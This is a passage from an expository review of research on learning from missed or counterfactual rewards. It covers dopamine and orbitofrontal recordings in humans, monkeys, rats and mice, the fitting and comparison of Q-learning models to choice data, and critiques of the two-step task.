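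Sands and colleagues fitted a temporal-difference (TD) model to the choices and used it to sort 1,164 dopamine responses. Over all the trials, responses to positive and negative TD errors did not differ significantly (P = 0.24). They did differ on trials with possible gains (P = 0.016), where dopamine rose more after positive errors within 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. These responses, recorded in people without Parkinson's disease, look like the reward prediction errors found in animals. Responses on trials with possible losses did not show this difference.

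The researchers then fitted a model with two separate learning systems, one for rewards and one for punishments. The punishment prediction error is the loss received minus the loss expected, so a player who expects to lose 50 cents on average and loses $1 has an error of +50 cents. Between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds after the event, dopamine was lower for positive punishment prediction errors than for negative ones (P = 0.0045). The two-system model also explained the choices better, both in the patients and in 42 healthy adults.

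Both models predict a drop in dopamine in the example, where the ordinary TD error is −50 cents. They differ in how they estimate the player's expectations, and so in which responses they label as better or worse than expected. Across the same 474 responses from trials with possible losses, those labeled better than expected differed reliably from those labeled worse under one model but not the other. The evidence for a separate punishment signal therefore depends on the fitted model, and it comes from only three patients.

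Sands and colleagues suggest that separate systems could also explain the combined signal in the investment game. If the brain treats a missed gain as a punishment, a small win in a rising market would combine a small reward with a large punishment, and dopamine could fall. The timing does not fit this explanation well, because the reversal in the investment game was already present at 0.2 seconds, while the response to punishments in Sands's task began at about 0.4 seconds. That task also did not vary the size of missed gains, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Kishida's finding.

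Barbosa, Bang and colleagues have since measured dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline together in the caudate of patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor. Dopamine changed when monetary offers in a social game differed from what the patients expected, so this result also concerns expectations more than missed payoffs. The combined signal could be tested directly by recording dopamine while patients with essential tremor play the investment game. If their dopamine also fell after small winning bets, Parkinson's disease and its treatment would be unlikely to explain the fall. A task with two options and independent payoffs could then show whether dopamine responds to the missed reward itself or to any rise in the market.

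## Signals of missed rewards in rats, mice and monkeys

To update the value of an option it rejected, a learner has to know what reward that option would have given. Recordings from single neurons in animals can show whether neurons encode this reward, which is hard to show with brain imaging or a carbon-fibre electrode in a patient's brain.

### Juice that a monkey sees but does not get

Ben Hayden, John Pearson and Michael Platt of Duke University recorded from monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, which monitors the results of actions. Duke's news release, *Monkeys found to wonder what might have been* (2009), compares their task to the game show "Let's Make a Deal". A monkey picked one of several hidden amounts of juice, then saw the amounts it had not picked. The more juice it had missed, the more likely it was to make a different choice on the next trial. The neurons that responded to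 juice the monkey received also responded, in much the same way, to juice it could have won.

Such neurons register how good an outcome was, but a learner that mistook a missed reward for one it had received would strengthen the wrong choice. *Distributed coding of actual and hypothetical outcomes* (Abe and Lee, 2011) looked for neurons that link each outcome to the right option. Three monkeys played rock-paper-scissors against a computer by looking at one of three targets. They received 2, 3 or 4 units of juice for a win, depending on the target. Shortly after each choice, all three targets changed colour to show how much juice each one gave or would have given.

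After a loss or a tie, the monkeys were more likely to pick the target that would have won than the other unchosen target. Standard Q-learning can't explain this, because it doesn't update the value of either one. A model with a delta rule for every target explained the choices better in more than 95% of sessions. In all three monkeys, its learning rate for missed payoffs was above zero but lower than the rate for payoffs they received. The monkeys earned no more by learning this way, because their computer opponent searched their past choices for patterns and exploited them.

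Missed rewards affected the activity of 21% of 308 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and 17% of 201 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. In 17% of the dorsolateral neurons, but only 8% of the orbitofrontal ones, the response also depended on which target would have given the reward. Neurons of this kind tended to respond similarly to a target's reward whether the monkey had received it or missed it (correlation about 0.3 in both areas). We would expect this if these neurons help to update the value of that target.

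These percentages may be somewhat too high. Within a block of trials, a given target nearly always had the same payoff when it won, so testing how a neuron responded to a larger payoff at that target mostly meant comparing different blocks. If the neuron's firing drifted over time, the drift could be mistaken for a response to the payoff, as in the search for action values in the striatum. But drift doesn't explain everything here. The three payoffs were rearranged among the targets between blocks, so a larger payoff at one target meant a smaller one at another. Drift should therefore tend to produce opposite responses to different targets, but the orbitofrontal neurons tended to respond to them in the same way (a correlation of 0.61).

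### Two prediction errors in one region

A response to a missed payoff is a prediction error only if it also depends on what the animal expected. Jahn, Grohn and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration*, used fMRI to look for such errors. Three macaques chose between two options that paid up to ten drops of juice. The monkeys first saw four sample payoffs and then made either one choice or four. In some sessions they saw only what the chosen option paid, and in others they saw what both options paid.

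When the monkeys saw only the payoff of the option they chose, they relied less on which option looked better if they had more choices left, as an animal should when it can still learn by exploring. With complete feedback, when they saw the payoffs of all the options, the number of choices left made no difference. In this condition, the monkeys also learned from the payoffs of the options they hadn't chosen and were less inclined to repeat their last choice.

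In complete-feedback sessions, activity in the central and medial orbitofrontal cortex fell with the payoff and rose with the expectation, for both the chosen and the unchosen option. This pattern meets the test that separates a prediction error from a response to reward, although activity fell as the error rose. Because activity changed in the same direction with both errors, the signal looks like the errors in a pair of delta rules and is not a comparison between the two payoffs. The human striatum did show such a comparison, with activity that rose with the reward received and fell with the reward missed.

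But a region that only added the two errors could not train anything. Errors of −1 for the chosen option and +4 for the other are a reason to switch, and the reverse is a reason to stay, yet both pairs add up to +3. Different neurons within the region may carry the two errors separately, which fMRI cannot show.

### A rat at an empty feeder

Experimenters showed the monkeys the payoff they had missed, but the rats in Steiner and Redish's 2012 maze study had to work it out. At the end of a central track, a rat turned left or right onto a path with two feeders. Depending on the day, the food was on the left, on the right, or on whichever side the rat had not visited last, and the rule changed without warning about halfway through the session. If the rat chose wrongly, both feeders on its path stayed empty.

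The feeders offered different flavours, and many of the 712 orbitofrontal neurons in the study fired more at some feeders than at others. The researchers could therefore tell which feeder's pattern the neurons' activity most resembled at any moment. When a rat arrived at an empty feeder, the activity first matched the pattern for that feeder. A second or two later, when no food had come, it shifted toward the pattern for the feeder on the other side, where the rat would have found food.

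A negative prediction error could explain the fading of the first pattern but not the appearance of the second. It also could not explain why the switch happened again at the second feeder on the path. That feeder was always empty if the first one was, so a trained rat would not have been surprised to find it empty.

The rat might instead have been planning its next lap. Steiner and Redish accept this as possible at the second feeder but think it unlikely at the first, because the rat still had another feeder to visit before it could start again. However, a rat could surely begin to plan before then. They claim only that the neurons represent "the counterfactual necessary for regret", and a learner that updates both sides of the maze would need the same information.

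### Restaurant row

Two years later, Steiner and Redish, in *Behavioral and neurophysiological correlates of regret in rat decision-making*, described a task that comes closer to separating regret from disappointment. Four rats ran round a circular track about a metre across, with four spokes leading to feeders, or "restaurants", that served banana, cherry, chocolate or plain food pellets. When a rat reached a spoke, the pitch of a tone indicated how long it would have to wait for food there, from 1 second to 30 (or 45 for two of the rats). The rat could wait or move on to the next restaurant, but it could not go back. It had one hour a day to earn all its food, so waiting at one restaurant left less time for the others.

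The rats usually waited if the delay was short and left if it was long. For each rat, flavour and day, the researchers calculated a threshold, the delay at which the rat was equally likely to wait or leave. An offer below the threshold counted as good and one above it as bad. In one case, a rat skipped an 8-second wait for cherry and then met a 25-second wait for banana at the next restaurant. Its threshold for both flavours was 18 seconds.

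The rat now had reason to regret its choice. The researchers compared these cases with two controls in which the rat also ended up with a bad offer but had made no mistake.

| Situation | Previous offer | What the rat did | Current offer | Where the rat tended to look | Restaurant its neurons represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible regret | Good | Skipped it | Bad | Back to the previous restaurant | Previous |
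| First control | Good | Waited and ate | Bad | Toward the current restaurant | Mainly current, then next |
| Second control | Bad | Skipped it | Bad | On to the next restaurant | Current and previous about equally |

The last column comes from a decoder, a statistical procedure that infers what neurons represent from their firing. The researchers first measured how fast each of 951 orbitofrontal and 633 ventral striatal neurons fired as the rat entered each restaurant, and while it was elsewhere on the track. Suppose one neuron fires 8 times a second at the entrance to cherry and twice a second in the other four conditions. Two spikes in a quarter of a second are then about 3.6 times as likely at cherry as in any of the others. If all five conditions were equally likely beforehand, the probability of cherry rises from 20% to 47%. Combining many neurons can give a much clearer answer. When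 decoding a visit, the researchers excluded it from the data used to estimate the firing rates.

The controls rule out the possibility that rats simply looked back whenever they met a bad offer, or whenever they had just skipped any offer, because they would then have looked back in at least one of the controls. When a rat skipped a good offer and then met another good one, its neurons strongly represented the current restaurant, so representing the previous restaurant was not just a lingering memory of the last place the rat had been.

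The neurons represented the entrance, where the rat had made its choice, much more clearly than the food it had missed. Steiner and Redish see a parallel with people, who report more regret about what they did than about the outcome they lost. This finding does not fit easily with learning models, because both the fictive error and the counterfactual prediction error depend on the missed payoff.

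### What the rats did next

After situations that might cause regret, the rats were more likely to wait for the bad offer than in the control conditions. When the food came, they spent about 15 seconds on it instead of the usual 25. Steiner and Redish interpret this as a response to the mistake.

Hunger could explain part of this behavior. The rats in the first control had just eaten, while those that skipped the good offer had not, and the difference in waiting was clearer in this comparison (P = 0.01). The rats in the second control had not just eaten either, and their difference in waiting from the rats that skipped the good offer fell short of significance (P = 0.06). Hunger explains the hurried eating less well, because the rats in the second control did not hurry.

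The definition of a mistake also depends on the threshold. When a wait is just below a rat's threshold, the rat leaves almost half the time, so some of these "mistakes" were close to a toss-up. In another published example, the rat skipped a 16-second wait when its threshold was 18 seconds. Its tastes may also have varied during the hour. A rat that happened to want banana might skip cherry and then accept a long wait for banana without regret, but it would have no reason to look back at the cherry.

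People in a similar situation did the opposite of the rats. In *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, they played virtual versions of the task, called Movie Row and Candy Row. After skipping a good offer and then getting a poor one, they were less likely to accept the poor one than in either control condition, and less likely to pause. Someone who regrets a choice might accept a poor offer to make up for the loss, or refuse it to avoid a second mistake. If both responses count as signs of regret, neither is much use for detecting it.

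### Could a learner without regret do the same?

A Q-learner that skips an offer and then meets a bad one has a negative TD error, because moving on turned out worse than predicted. The offers were random and independent, so the average value of moving on didn't depend on what the rat had just skipped. The error should therefore be the same whether the skipped offer was good or bad, and it can't explain the difference between possible regret and the second control.

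An extra update for the unchosen option does not solve this. The rat already knew from the tone how long it would have had to wait at the restaurant it skipped, so it learns nothing more about that restaurant from a bad offer at the next one. In the earlier maze, by contrast, an empty feeder was evidence that the other side had food.

A learner that compares the two offers matches the rats' behavior better. Suppose each offer is worth its threshold minus its delay, in seconds. The cherry offer was worth 18 − 8 = +10 and the banana offer 18 − 25 = −7, so the rat skipped an offer worth 17 seconds more than the next one. If both offers had been worth −7, the difference would have been zero. This difference resembles a fictive error, and a learner could use it to lower the value of skipping, even if the learner felt nothing. It would then be more willing to wait at the next restaurant, as the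 rats were. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the comparison in the economists' theory of regret than for the simple updating of unchosen options.

### Mice that stop changing their minds

In *Mice learn to avoid regret* (2018), Brian Sweis, Mark Thomas and David Redish used a mouse version of restaurant row to study how mice learn to avoid mistakes, as distinct from how they respond to a single one. *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex* describes the layout. Each restaurant has an offer zone, where the mouse hears how long the delay will be, and a wait zone, which it enters to accept. The mouse can still leave during the countdown, but it loses the time it has already waited.

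Sweis and colleagues tested 31 mice for 70 days. After a mouse had accepted a bad offer and then quit, it was more willing to wait at the next restaurant and ate faster there, much like the rats. Over several weeks, the mice came to deliberate more in the offer zone, so they had less reason to quit later. This change continued even when it no longer brought them food any faster. The researchers concluded that the mice were learning to avoid regret.

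The result suggests that the mice were not learning from the rate of food alone. But an ordinary value learner would behave the same way if abandoned waits were unpleasant for some other reason, such as wasted effort or frustration. A small penalty for each one would gradually teach the animal to decide earlier, without any comparison to what it might have done.

### Whether "regret" is the right word

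Science News reported the 2014 study under the headline *Rats feel regret, experiment finds*. Nedelisky (2014), in *Brother Rat?*, thought this popular reading had drawn dozens of news outlets to such a technical article. Steiner and Redish themselves wrote of "something akin to human regret".

National Geographic (2014) reports Redish's view that researchers can't study regret just by asking people how they feel, so they look for signs of it in behaviour and the brain. Live Science's *Like Humans, Rats Experience Regret, Study Suggests* adds that even if a rat could say it felt regret, that would not prove it did. That is reasonable, but reports of feelings have been important in the human research, where they are a large part of the evidence that Camille's patients with orbitofrontal damage felt no regret. Rats can't give such reports for researchers to compare with the neural signs.

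The word "regret" is defensible if it means that an animal responds to a worse outcome by returning to the choice that led to it. Neither looking back nor the activity of orbitofrontal neurons can show whether this feels like anything to a rat.

### Do the signals affect later choices?

None of the recording experiments altered the signals, so they can show only that a signal accompanied a change in choice. The mouse study of LINC00473 raised the activity of a gene in the medial prefrontal cortex, which affected how mice changed their minds, but it did not target a signal of missed reward.

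The evidence linking these signals to later choices is mixed. According to Abe and Lee, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex in Hayden's experiment predicted what the monkey would do next. In their own experiment, after accounting for the payoffs, they found that only 4.9% of dorsolateral neurons and 6.5% of orbitofrontal neurons predicted the next choice, about as many as expected by chance. They suggest this was because the payoffs in their game did not indicate the best next move. The cingulate cortex may also be more involved in switching between strategies.

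In the macaque imaging study, the monkeys made more use of the unchosen option's payoffs in sessions where the medial orbitofrontal cortex showed a stronger prediction error for that option. The evidence for this relation was weak (P = 0.045 in a one-sided test, about 0.09 in a two-sided test), and the relation was absent in the central orbitofrontal cortex. Jahn and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

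In the rats, the neurons represented the previous restaurant more strongly, relative to the current one, when the rat went on to wait for the bad offer. This difference appeared only after a possible regret, as expected if the signal influences the choice, but it narrowly missed significance in both the orbitofrontal cortex (P = 0.051) and the ventral striatum (P = 0.057). Even a significant correlation would not show whether the memory of the skipped restaurant made the rat wait, or whether a rat that had already decided to wait had more time to recall it.

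## How Q-learning is fitted to choices, and what a good fit shows

Researchers usually fit a model to choices first, then look for its prediction errors in neurons and brain scans. In many papers, they also treat the fit itself as evidence. If Q-learning predicted the choices better than a few other models did, they conclude that the people or animals use it.

### Fitting three choices

Suppose a person plays two slot machines, A and B, that pay 1 or nothing. The person picks A and wins, picks A again and gets nothing, then picks B and wins. In a task like this, Q-learning is just the delta rule. To fit it, the researcher proposes a learning rate and a β, say α = 0.5 and β = 2, starts both machines' values at zero and works through the trials in order. On each trial, softmax turns the machines' current values into the probability of the choice the person then made.

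| Trial | Q_A | Q_B | Choice | Model's probability of that choice | Reward | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.50 | 1 | Q_A becomes 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | A | 0.73 | 0 | Q_A becomes 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | B | 0.38 | 1 | Q_B becomes 0.5 |

The likelihood is the product of the three probabilities, about 0.14. Tossing a coin for every choice would give 0.125, so these settings are barely better than chance. Over hundreds of trials the product becomes too small for a computer to handle accurately, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which here sum to −1.98.

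The researcher then looks for settings with a higher likelihood. Raising α to 0.9 gives a likelihood of 0.20. With α at 1, the likelihood approaches its upper bound of 0.25 as β grows without limit. These settings would describe a person who remembers only the latest result from each machine and never picks the one that looks worse. Three choices are too little evidence for that conclusion. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, warn that an estimate at the edge of its allowed range often indicates a problem.

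### Searching for the best parameters

A researcher fitting two parameters can try a fine grid of combinations. With more parameters, a program usually starts from a guess and adjusts them as long as the likelihood improves. It may stop at a combination that fits better than nearby ones but isn't the best overall. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, showed that a wide family of these models lacks convexity, the mathematical property that would rule this out. As a precaution, researchers usually repeat the search from many starting points and keep the best result.

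A harder problem is that changes in α and β can have similar effects on choices. For example, one learner might have α = 0.1 and β = 5, and another α = 0.2 and β = 2.5. If both values start at zero and choosing A is rewarded once, each learner has a 62% chance of choosing A next, because only the product of α and β matters at that point. The learners differ in how fast the effect fades. After ten more tries of A without a reward, the chances are 54% and 51%, a difference that would take a lot of data to detect. A drug that seems to change people's learning rate may therefore have changed how strongly values influence their choices.

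Researchers use a check called parameter recovery to find out whether an experiment can separate the parameters. They simulate learners with known parameters, fit the model to the simulated choices, and compare the fitted values with the true ones. Wilson and Collins did this with 1,000 simulated learners, each making 1,000 choices between machines that paid off 20% and 80% of the time. The fits recovered both parameters fairly well when β was between 1 and 10, and less well outside that range. Many experiments collect far fewer choices. Real people also don't follow the model exactly, so parameter recovery shows how well the fitting works in the best case.

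*A Healthy Fear of the Unknown* suggests checking a fitted learning rate by designing a task where the researcher can also calculate the rate directly from single trials. If the two values disagree, the model probably has the wrong structure.

### Forgetting, repetition and unequal learning rates

Researchers usually use more than two parameters. Some let the values of unchosen options decay. In the "forgetting Q-learning" that Zhu and colleagues describe, these values move toward zero at the learning rate, so in the example above Q_A would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 after the person picked B. Others use one learning rate for outcomes better than expected and another for worse ones.

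A third common addition is perseveration, the tendency to repeat past choices whatever they paid. Wilson and Collins model it with a "choice kernel", a running record of how often the person has recently chosen each option:

K(a) ← K(a) + α_K [ c − K(a) ]

Here c is 1 if the person has just chosen option a and 0 otherwise, and α_K sets how fast the record changes. Reward does not appear in the kernel. Softmax then uses β Q(a) + β_K K(a) instead of β Q(a) alone, where β_K is the strength of the habit.

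If a model leaves out perseveration, perseveration can look like learning. Suppose two machines each pay off half the time, and someone picks machine A on 90% of trials out of habit, ignoring rewards. The person wins on A in 45% of trials and on B in 5%, so the forgetting model gives A a much higher value than B. The model therefore predicts the preference for A, and the fit wrongly suggests that the person is following rewards.

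Perseveration can also be mistaken for unequal learning rates. Suppose both machines start with a value of 0.5 and β is 4. One learner has a single learning rate of 0.3 and a habit that adds 0.4 to the softmax score of the machine it chose last. Another has no such habit, but its learning rate is 0.5 when an outcome is better than expected and 0.1 when it is worse.

| Learner | Lead of the last choice after a win | After no reward |
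|---|---|---|
| One learning rate, with a habit | 4 × 0.15 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 4 × (−0.15) + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| Two learning rates, no habit | 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 | 4 × (−0.05) = −0.2 |

Both learners repeat a winning choice 73% of the time and a losing one 45% of the time. A researcher who fitted only the model with two learning rates would conclude that the first learner neglects bad news, although it learns equally from good and bad news. But if each learner wins on A and then gets nothing from B, the one with a habit repeats B 31% of the time and the other 23%, because the habit now favours B while the extra value from the win stays with A. Given enough data, a researcher can therefore tell the two explanations apart by fitting a model that includes both.

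Behaviour that the researcher isn't studying can also distort the parameter estimates if the model leaves it out. Wilson and Collins simulated learners who favoured the machine on one side. Fitting a model without this bias made the estimates of both α and β much less accurate.

### Choosing between models

A model with more parameters nearly always has a higher likelihood, because it can bend itself to the accidents of one data set. Researchers can guard against this by testing each model on choices they left out of the fit. Or they can penalise the extra parameters, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

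BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + k ln T

where k is the number of parameters and T the number of trials. The lowest score wins. Suppose Q-learning, with two parameters, has a log-likelihood of −110 on 200 choices, which gives a BIC of 230.6. Adding a choice kernel brings in two more parameters and raises the log-likelihood to −106. The BIC is then 233.2, so the simpler model wins. If the log-likelihood had risen to −102, the BIC would have been 225.2 and the kernel would have earned its place.

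Model comparison can favour a simpler model even when it is wrong. Wilson and Collins simulated five kinds of player: those that chose at random, those that stayed after a win and shifted after a loss, those that followed the delta rule, those that followed a choice kernel, and those that combined the delta rule with the kernel. When the players were fairly noisy, BIC identified the combined kind only 30% of the time. Assuming that all five kinds were equally common, a player that BIC classified as random had a 54% chance of being random, while one it classified as combined had a 97% chance of being combined. This method therefore gives weaker evidence when it finds no perseveration than when it finds some.

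### A model that fits well and behaves wrongly

Model comparison ranks only the models the researcher thought of. Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin argued in 2017 that researchers should also simulate the winning model and reject it if it can't reproduce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. In their example, which Wilson and Collins retell, a simulated reinforcement learner plays a game in which the good and bad options sometimes swap. A model that only repeats past choices fits this learner's choices better than one that stays after a win and shifts after a loss. But the repeating model's choices don't depend on reward, so when simulated on the game, it has no way to find the good option after a swap.

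For example, suppose a learner wins on 80% of trials and repeats its choice 95% of the time after a win and 70% of the time after a loss, which makes 90% overall. A model that always gives a 90% chance of repeating assigns the learner's choices an average probability of 0.72 (a geometric mean, as the likelihood requires). The win-stay, lose-shift rule predicts only 82% of choices correctly, because the learner usually stays after a loss, and the highest average probability it can assign is 0.62. The repeating model therefore fits better, even though it ignores reward and the learner responds to it.

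This failure doesn't show in the fit because the model predicts each choice from the learner's own earlier choices. After a swap, the learner discovers the better option, and the model then predicts that the learner will keep choosing it. In a simulation, the model instead makes each choice based only on its own earlier ones.

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by performing better than the learner it was fitted to. Wilson and Collins simulated a "blind" learner that did not see which of three pictures was on the screen and so learned a single value for each action. A model that learned separate values for each picture predicted the blind learner's choices better than those of a learner that did learn separate values, because the blind learner's choices were less noisy. But when they simulated the fitted model, it learned the task far better than the blind learner had.

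### The two-step task

All these difficulties arise in bandit tasks, which can't test how Q-learning handles the situations that follow a choice. The main behavioural test of this is the two-step task. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced it to separate model-free learning from model-based choice, in which a person works out where each action is likely to lead.

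Seventeen people each played about 200 trials. On each trial, they chose between two Tibetan characters. One led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other had the reverse odds. Each screen offered two more characters, which paid either money or nothing. Each of these four characters' chance of paying drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning.

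Trials with a rare transition help distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose someone picks the character that usually leads to pink, lands on blue and wins. A model-free learner that credits the reward to the first choice has a reason to repeat it, while a planner has a reason to switch, since the other character leads to blue more often. If the best option on each screen was worth 0.5 and the win raises the one on blue to 0.7, the planner now values the first character at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the other at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64.

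In a model-free learner, a reward makes repeating the first choice more likely whichever screen followed. In a planner, a reward makes repetition more likely after a common transition and less likely after a rare one. People showed a mixture of the two patterns. Reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. They also tended to repeat their first choice regardless of reward, so the fitted model needed a term for perseveration.

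Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that based choices on a weighted average of the two kinds of value, with a median weight of 39% on model-based values and 61% on model-free values. This mixed model beat simpler versions, but the researchers estimated that it best described only 48% of people. It also left much of the behaviour unpredicted. The median log-likelihood implies that the model gave a typical person's choices an average probability of about 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50.

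Brain scans of the same people showed that prediction errors in the ventral striatum reflected both model-based and model-free values, and the model-based part was larger in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues had expected only model-free values there. They suggest that the two kinds of learning may be less separate than the standard theory holds, perhaps because predictions from a model help train the stored values.

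The model-free part of their model was SARSA rather than Q-learning, and they did not compare the two. The task could in principle distinguish them, because SARSA should give the first choice a lower value than Q-learning does whenever someone takes the worse option on the next screen. But the difference would be hard to detect in people's choices, because the chances of payment never differ by more than 50 percentage points and the final reward can also change the first choice's value. In the fits, that reward did update the first choice's value directly, alongside the update from the value of the next screen.

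### Did people misunderstand the task?

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare came to doubt the mixed result by accident. Their essay *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* describes a two-step task they ran in which reward sometimes made people *less* likely to repeat a choice, which neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. The signs of model-free learning then disappeared.

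A planner with a wrong model of the task can look partly model-free. In a conference poster, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated planners that learned quickly from common transitions (a learning rate of 0.8) and slowly from rare ones (0.2), as a person might if they thought the rare ones were flukes. For simplicity, suppose each screen has a single option with a value of 0.5. A win after a common transition raises the value of the usual screen to 0.9, which puts the first choice ahead of its rival by 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16. A win after a rare transition raises the other screen only to 0.6, which puts the first choice behind by 0.04. On average, reward favours repeating the choice, which is the supposed mark of model-free learning, even though this learner only plans. The standard analysis classified these planners as mixtures of the two strategies, along with planners that wrongly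 believed one of the first characters was unlucky.

The story instructions had a large effect on real people. The median model-based weight was 0.76 in a version about magic carpets and 0.79 in one about spaceships, compared with 0.39 in Daw's study and 0.27 in a later study of 206 people with abstract instructions. Reward still had some effect in the spaceship version, but the effect was about as large when the next trial used a different picture with the same meaning. A learner that only strengthens its response to the rewarded picture would not show this effect with a different one.

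The mixed model also failed the test that Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin recommend. When Feher da Silva and Hare simulated it with the best-fitting parameters, it did not reproduce how people's choices depended on the previous four trials. In their full 2020 paper, they concluded that people mainly plan in this task and that many misunderstand how it works. Hanan Shteingart and Yonatan Loewenstein had made the related point in a 2014 review that a reinforcement learner needs some idea of a task's possible situations and actions before it can learn their values, and that experimenters cannot assume people start with the right one.

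Instructions also affect behaviour in other versions of the task. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) tested people before and after explaining the structure of a similar task. Participants' behaviour was model-free at first, and only a minority began to plan through experience alone. The explanation greatly increased planning. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, 21 people who did not know which feature of the first options controlled the transitions showed an effect of reward but no sign of planning. These results fit the idea that people fall back on stored values when they can't plan, but they also fit Feher da Silva and Hare's idea, since people who have not been told the rules may plan with wrong ones.

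*A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* shows that small changes to the task's design can alter the pattern of choices expected from each strategy, so researchers can't apply the original test unchanged to a new version. In some versions, a model-free learner's choices can look like those of a planner.

### Effects of reward that survive clear instructions

*Model-free decision making resists improved instructions and is enhanced by stimulus-response associations* (2023), a replication with the story instructions, supports part of the criticism. The instructions made people plan more, but an effect of reward remained. This effect was stronger when the options stayed in fixed places on the screen, so that people could link each picture to one movement. Misunderstanding the transitions would not obviously have effects that depend on where the pictures were.

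*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence. In its main task, people chose between two coloured options, which appeared on random sides. Only the colour affected the chance of a reward. In one experiment, half of the 504 people read a story in which the wind blew coloured leaves to the left or right, and a wizard paid for the colours he liked. Everyone had to answer every quiz question correctly before starting.

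On some trials, neither colour from the previous trial was on offer, so whether the last choice had been rewarded should not have mattered. But people who had read the story chose the same side again 47% of the time after a reward and 44% after no reward. With abstract instructions, the figures were 48% and 43%. The effect did not fade over three days of practice in another group of 158 people, and it also appeared in a reanalysis of a two-step experiment with story instructions.

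This result does not depend on a fitted model. Perseveration doesn't explain it either, because people switched sides more than half the time, and reward made them switch less. They knew that the side was irrelevant but still gave it credit for the reward. The effect is small, but it suggests that misunderstanding can't account for all the apparent model-free learning in people. It does not favour Q-learning over SARSA or an actor-critic, since any of them could give credit to a side of the screen.

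### More than two kinds of learner

Researchers still use the two-way division. For example, *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe how people plan more when a task rewards planning. In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) object to treating the two algorithms as two systems in the mind. They argue that the division can distort research questions and leaves out many components of learning.

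Later modelling of the two-step task supports them. *Signatures of Perseveration and Heuristic-Based Directed Exploration in Two-Step Sequential Decision Task* extends the standard models with other influences on choice, including perseveration and a simple form of exploration. It also notes that models rank differently across data sets, with one group's more elaborate models doing best on some of them but not on data collected online or in a task with electric shocks.

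The fitted weight is therefore a poor guide to what a person is doing. Someone with a weight of 0.39 may combine planning with stored values, may only plan but with a mistaken idea of the transitions, or may understand the task perfectly and still give some credit to the button they pressed.

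## How people choose after seeing the forgone outcome

Bandit tasks with complete feedback are well suited to studying how people use forgone outcomes. People who see both payoffs choose better, but they also seem to value their own results differently, which can lead them to prefer the wrong option later.

### Avoiding a loss comes to count as a gain

People learn to avoid losses at least as well as they learn to win, but the delta rule predicts that they should do worse with losses. A person who has learned to avoid a losing option mostly receives nothing, and under the rule, receiving nothing can't raise a value above zero. Once the person stops choosing the bad option, they also stop learning how bad it is. If all values start at zero, the gap between the better and the worse option therefore stays smaller with losses than with gains.

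Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, proposed that people score each outcome against the average for the options on offer. They scanned 28 people who chose between symbols in fixed pairs, each shown 24 times. In the gain pairs, one symbol won 50 cents on 75% of trials and the other on 25%. In the loss pairs, one symbol lost 50 cents on 25% of trials and the other on 75%. For half the pairs of each kind, people also saw the outcome of the symbol they had not chosen. They picked the better symbol on 73% of gain trials and 74% of loss trials when they saw only the chosen symbol's outcome, and on 83% and 86% when they saw both.

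The model keeps a running average V for each pair and subtracts it from every outcome:

V ← V + α_V [ (r_C + r_U)/2 − V ]

Q_C ← Q_C + α_C [ (r_C − V) − Q_C ]

The model updates the chosen and unchosen options with the same form of rule. If the forgone outcome stays hidden, the model substitutes the learner's estimate of the unchosen option. In a loss pair, V approaches −25 cents, so avoiding a loss counts as 0 − (−25) = +25 and reinforces the choice. The fitted learning rates averaged 0.19 for obtained outcomes, 0.15 for forgone ones and 0.33 for V. The model's BIC was 319, compared with 325 for a Q-learner that did not subtract V from outcomes.

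### Preferring the worse option

Stronger evidence came from a surprise test at the end. People saw the eight symbols from the last session in every possible pairing, including ones they had not seen before, and said which symbol was worth more. They got no feedback, and no money was at stake. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they picked each symbol.

| Symbol | True average per trial | Picked, after complete feedback | Picked, after partial feedback |
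|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +37.5 cents | 83% | 78% |
| Wins 25% of the time | +12.5 cents | 40% | 51% |
| Loses 25% of the time | −12.5 cents | 61% | 45% |
| Loses 75% of the time | −37.5 cents | 17% | 25% |

After complete feedback, people favoured a symbol that lost money but was the better of its pair over one that made money but was the worse of its pair. A model that learned from absolute outcomes would have picked the losing symbol 37% of the time and the winning symbol 66% of the time. The relative model predicted 62% and 38%, close to what people did.

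The relative model also explains why people still ranked the best winning symbol above the best losing one. With unlimited practice, both would be worth +12.5 in the model (37.5 − 25 and −12.5 + 25). But the fitted averages (V) for the gain and loss pairs ended up only 33.6 cents apart instead of 50. If V was about +17 for the gain pair and −17 for the loss pair, the best winning symbol was worth about +21 and the best losing symbol about +4.

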